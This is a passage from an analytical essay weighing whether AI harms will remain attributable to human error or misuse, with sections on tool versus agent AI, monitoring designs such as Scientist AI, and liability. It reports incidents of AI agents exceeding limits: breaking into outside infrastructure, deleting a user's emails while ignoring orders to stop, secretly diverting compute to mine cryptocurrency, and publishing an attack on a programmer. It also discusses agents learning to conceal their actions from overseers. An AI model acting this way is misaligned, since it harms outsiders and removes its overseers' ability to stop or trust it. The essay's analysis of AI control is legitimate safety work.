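The essay favours audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes, over requiring a person to approve every action, which it argues would make approval a formality. It predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, and that companies will pay for this work because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Its evidence from cars is that Waymo, the most cautious of four developers, did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving division. Four companies are a small sample, and a crash is unusually easy for customers and regulators to notice.

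In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate the thesis as a claim about timing, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. They also write that keeping AI under control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for the claim about timing. The main model was an internal one, and OpenAI says the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. The models misbehaved in a test, where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a developer to discover bad behaviour, but the test itself harmed an outsider.

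Their thesis is also narrower than the projection premise. They aim to describe the median outcome, which leaves the question of rare catastrophes largely open. They exclude military AI. They count misalignment as a separate risk from misuse and accidents, so they don't claim that a person will always be at fault. In a footnote to the guide, they admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They also describe the thesis as a prescription as well as a prediction, so part of it is advice about keeping control, which people may not follow.

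Their later essays make further concessions. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. To counter misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, and they argue that restricting what AI companies may release would cost more and work less well. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) seek a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers. They call the summer's break-ins "loss-of-control incidents" rather than treating them as routine security failures.

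### Warnings about losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes misuse, in which someone uses a working system to do harm, from malfunction, which can cause harm that nobody wanted. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and scenarios in which people lose control of a system and have no clear way to regain it.

This classification doesn't show how likely either kind is, but it separates cases that need different remedies, which a single heading of "human error or misuse" would group together. Checking customers' identities might have stopped the spies who used Claude, but it would have done nothing about OpenAI's own tests.

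Some people who warn about losing control of AI also reason from a short record. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, sees a pattern in three incidents within three weeks. One agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while ignoring her orders to stop, and a third secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. These cases show that agents can do such things, but not how often they do, because nobody reports the times when an agent follows instructions.

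The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, concedes that the incidents so far have done little serious damage, but thinks losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Her figure is an impression, and it's hard to say what would count as halfway to a takeover.

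Cotra also warned that future groups of agents could get better at hiding what they had done, and that companies could cover up the problem instead of fixing it. This matters more for the record premise than her other point. A car that runs a red light doesn't hide the fact, but if agents learned to conceal their actions, the record would show fewer machine failures even as the real number rose. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help developers detect it. They may be right, but the value of the record would then depend on whether detection keeps up with concealment.

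Some evidence suggests that the past record may not predict what more autonomous AI will do. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology had participants act out a loss of control at a leading AI developer. The institute concluded in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Because the scenario was invented, the exercises are better at revealing missing procedures than at predicting what would happen in a real emergency.

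### The pressure to turn tools into agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could stay a tool. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was criticising an organisation that he thought had assumed advanced AI would be an agent. His distinction concerns what a program does with its answer:

- Both kinds of program calculate which action, A, would best achieve some measure, P, given the data they have.
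- A tool then shows A to the user, along with its likely results.
- An agent carries out A.

His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can reject it, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky thought advanced AI that worked this way would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. He also thought people should expect advanced AI to work this way, since practically all software up to then could run as a tool. This prediction was also based on a past record, and it has been only partly right. Language models can still just answer questions, as he expected, but developers have also connected them to browsers, email and other software and sold them as agents.

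Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and that the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is reasonable advice, but it means that whether AI remains a tool depends on how well people resist the temptation to build agents.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that firms will do a poor job of resisting the pressure to let AI act without a person. One reason is that human involvement limits speed. If a person takes a share *h* of the total time needed for each decision, better software can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program whose human overseer takes up half the time can at most double its speed. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for more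 of the delay, and firms gain more by removing them. Customers also tend to want the result rather than advice. People who ask Google Maps for a route want to reach their destination, and a driverless taxi takes them there.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A program that can choose which data to examine, run an experiment or look something up should learn more from the same effort than one that only receives what people give it. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough experience it should perform at least as well as a tool. This is plausible as an argument about performance, but it doesn't account for mistakes. An agent can cause harm that a tool can't, so a cautious buyer may still prefer the tool. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow the change.

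Gwern also writes that human error now causes most airline accidents because pilots remain as overseers of the autopilot, and that it is unclear whether they make flying safer on balance. If that is right, a record full of human error is an argument for removing the humans. Defenders of the projection premise may not welcome this argument, because a company that did so would create the kind of machine about which the record provides the least evidence.

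Others expect tools to become agents even if nobody plans it. *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a planning program for the best way to reach a goal with the available resources, the program is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, claims that training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers want that. How general this tendency is remains uncertain.

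### Designing AI to be only a tool

Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that developers should build powerful AI without agency. Their design, Scientist AI, is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer.

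Such a system could also check an ordinary agent's actions before the agent took them. It would estimate the probability that an action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was above a limit people had set. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, for example, it would block an action that it estimated had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. This would work only if its estimates were accurate for unfamiliar actions, which matter most.

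The design also faces Karnofsky's problem. Someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and feeding its answer to a program that carries out the action. Advice that looks harmless can also mislead. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary of a plan might leave out an important drawback, and notes that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

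Whether or not Scientist AI would work, the proposal assumes that engineers have to make an AI system a tool and keep it one. Nobody would need a new design if every computing system were already a tool, with no goals or actions of its own. Someone who wants the projection premise to come true therefore has a reason to support this kind of research, but little reason to assume it will succeed.

### Being answerable and preventing harm

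Even if the projection premise is true in the sense that somebody is answerable for every harm AI ever does, the harm would be no smaller and might be no easier to prevent.

Accidents can be hard to prevent even when everyone involved is trying. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that when a system's many parts affect one another in unexpected ways and trouble spreads quickly, some accidents will happen however careful the operators are. Investigators can still identify the people who designed and ran the system. Punishing them may be just, but their successors will have to run the same system unless somebody simplifies it or shuts it down.

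Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harms it can afford to pay for, but it works less well for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $1 billion is considering a test with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The test would do $1 billion of damage on average. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own average loss is only $1 million, and it would profit on average if the test earned more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that a careless company eventually going out of business would be little consolation if it took down civilization with it.

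Misuse can be a serious danger even when a person is clearly to blame. Writers in the Breakthrough Journal doubt that AI agents act of their own volition, but they add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. If someone uses AI to attack a hospital's computers, police may catch that person and bring them to court, but patients will already have missed their treatment.
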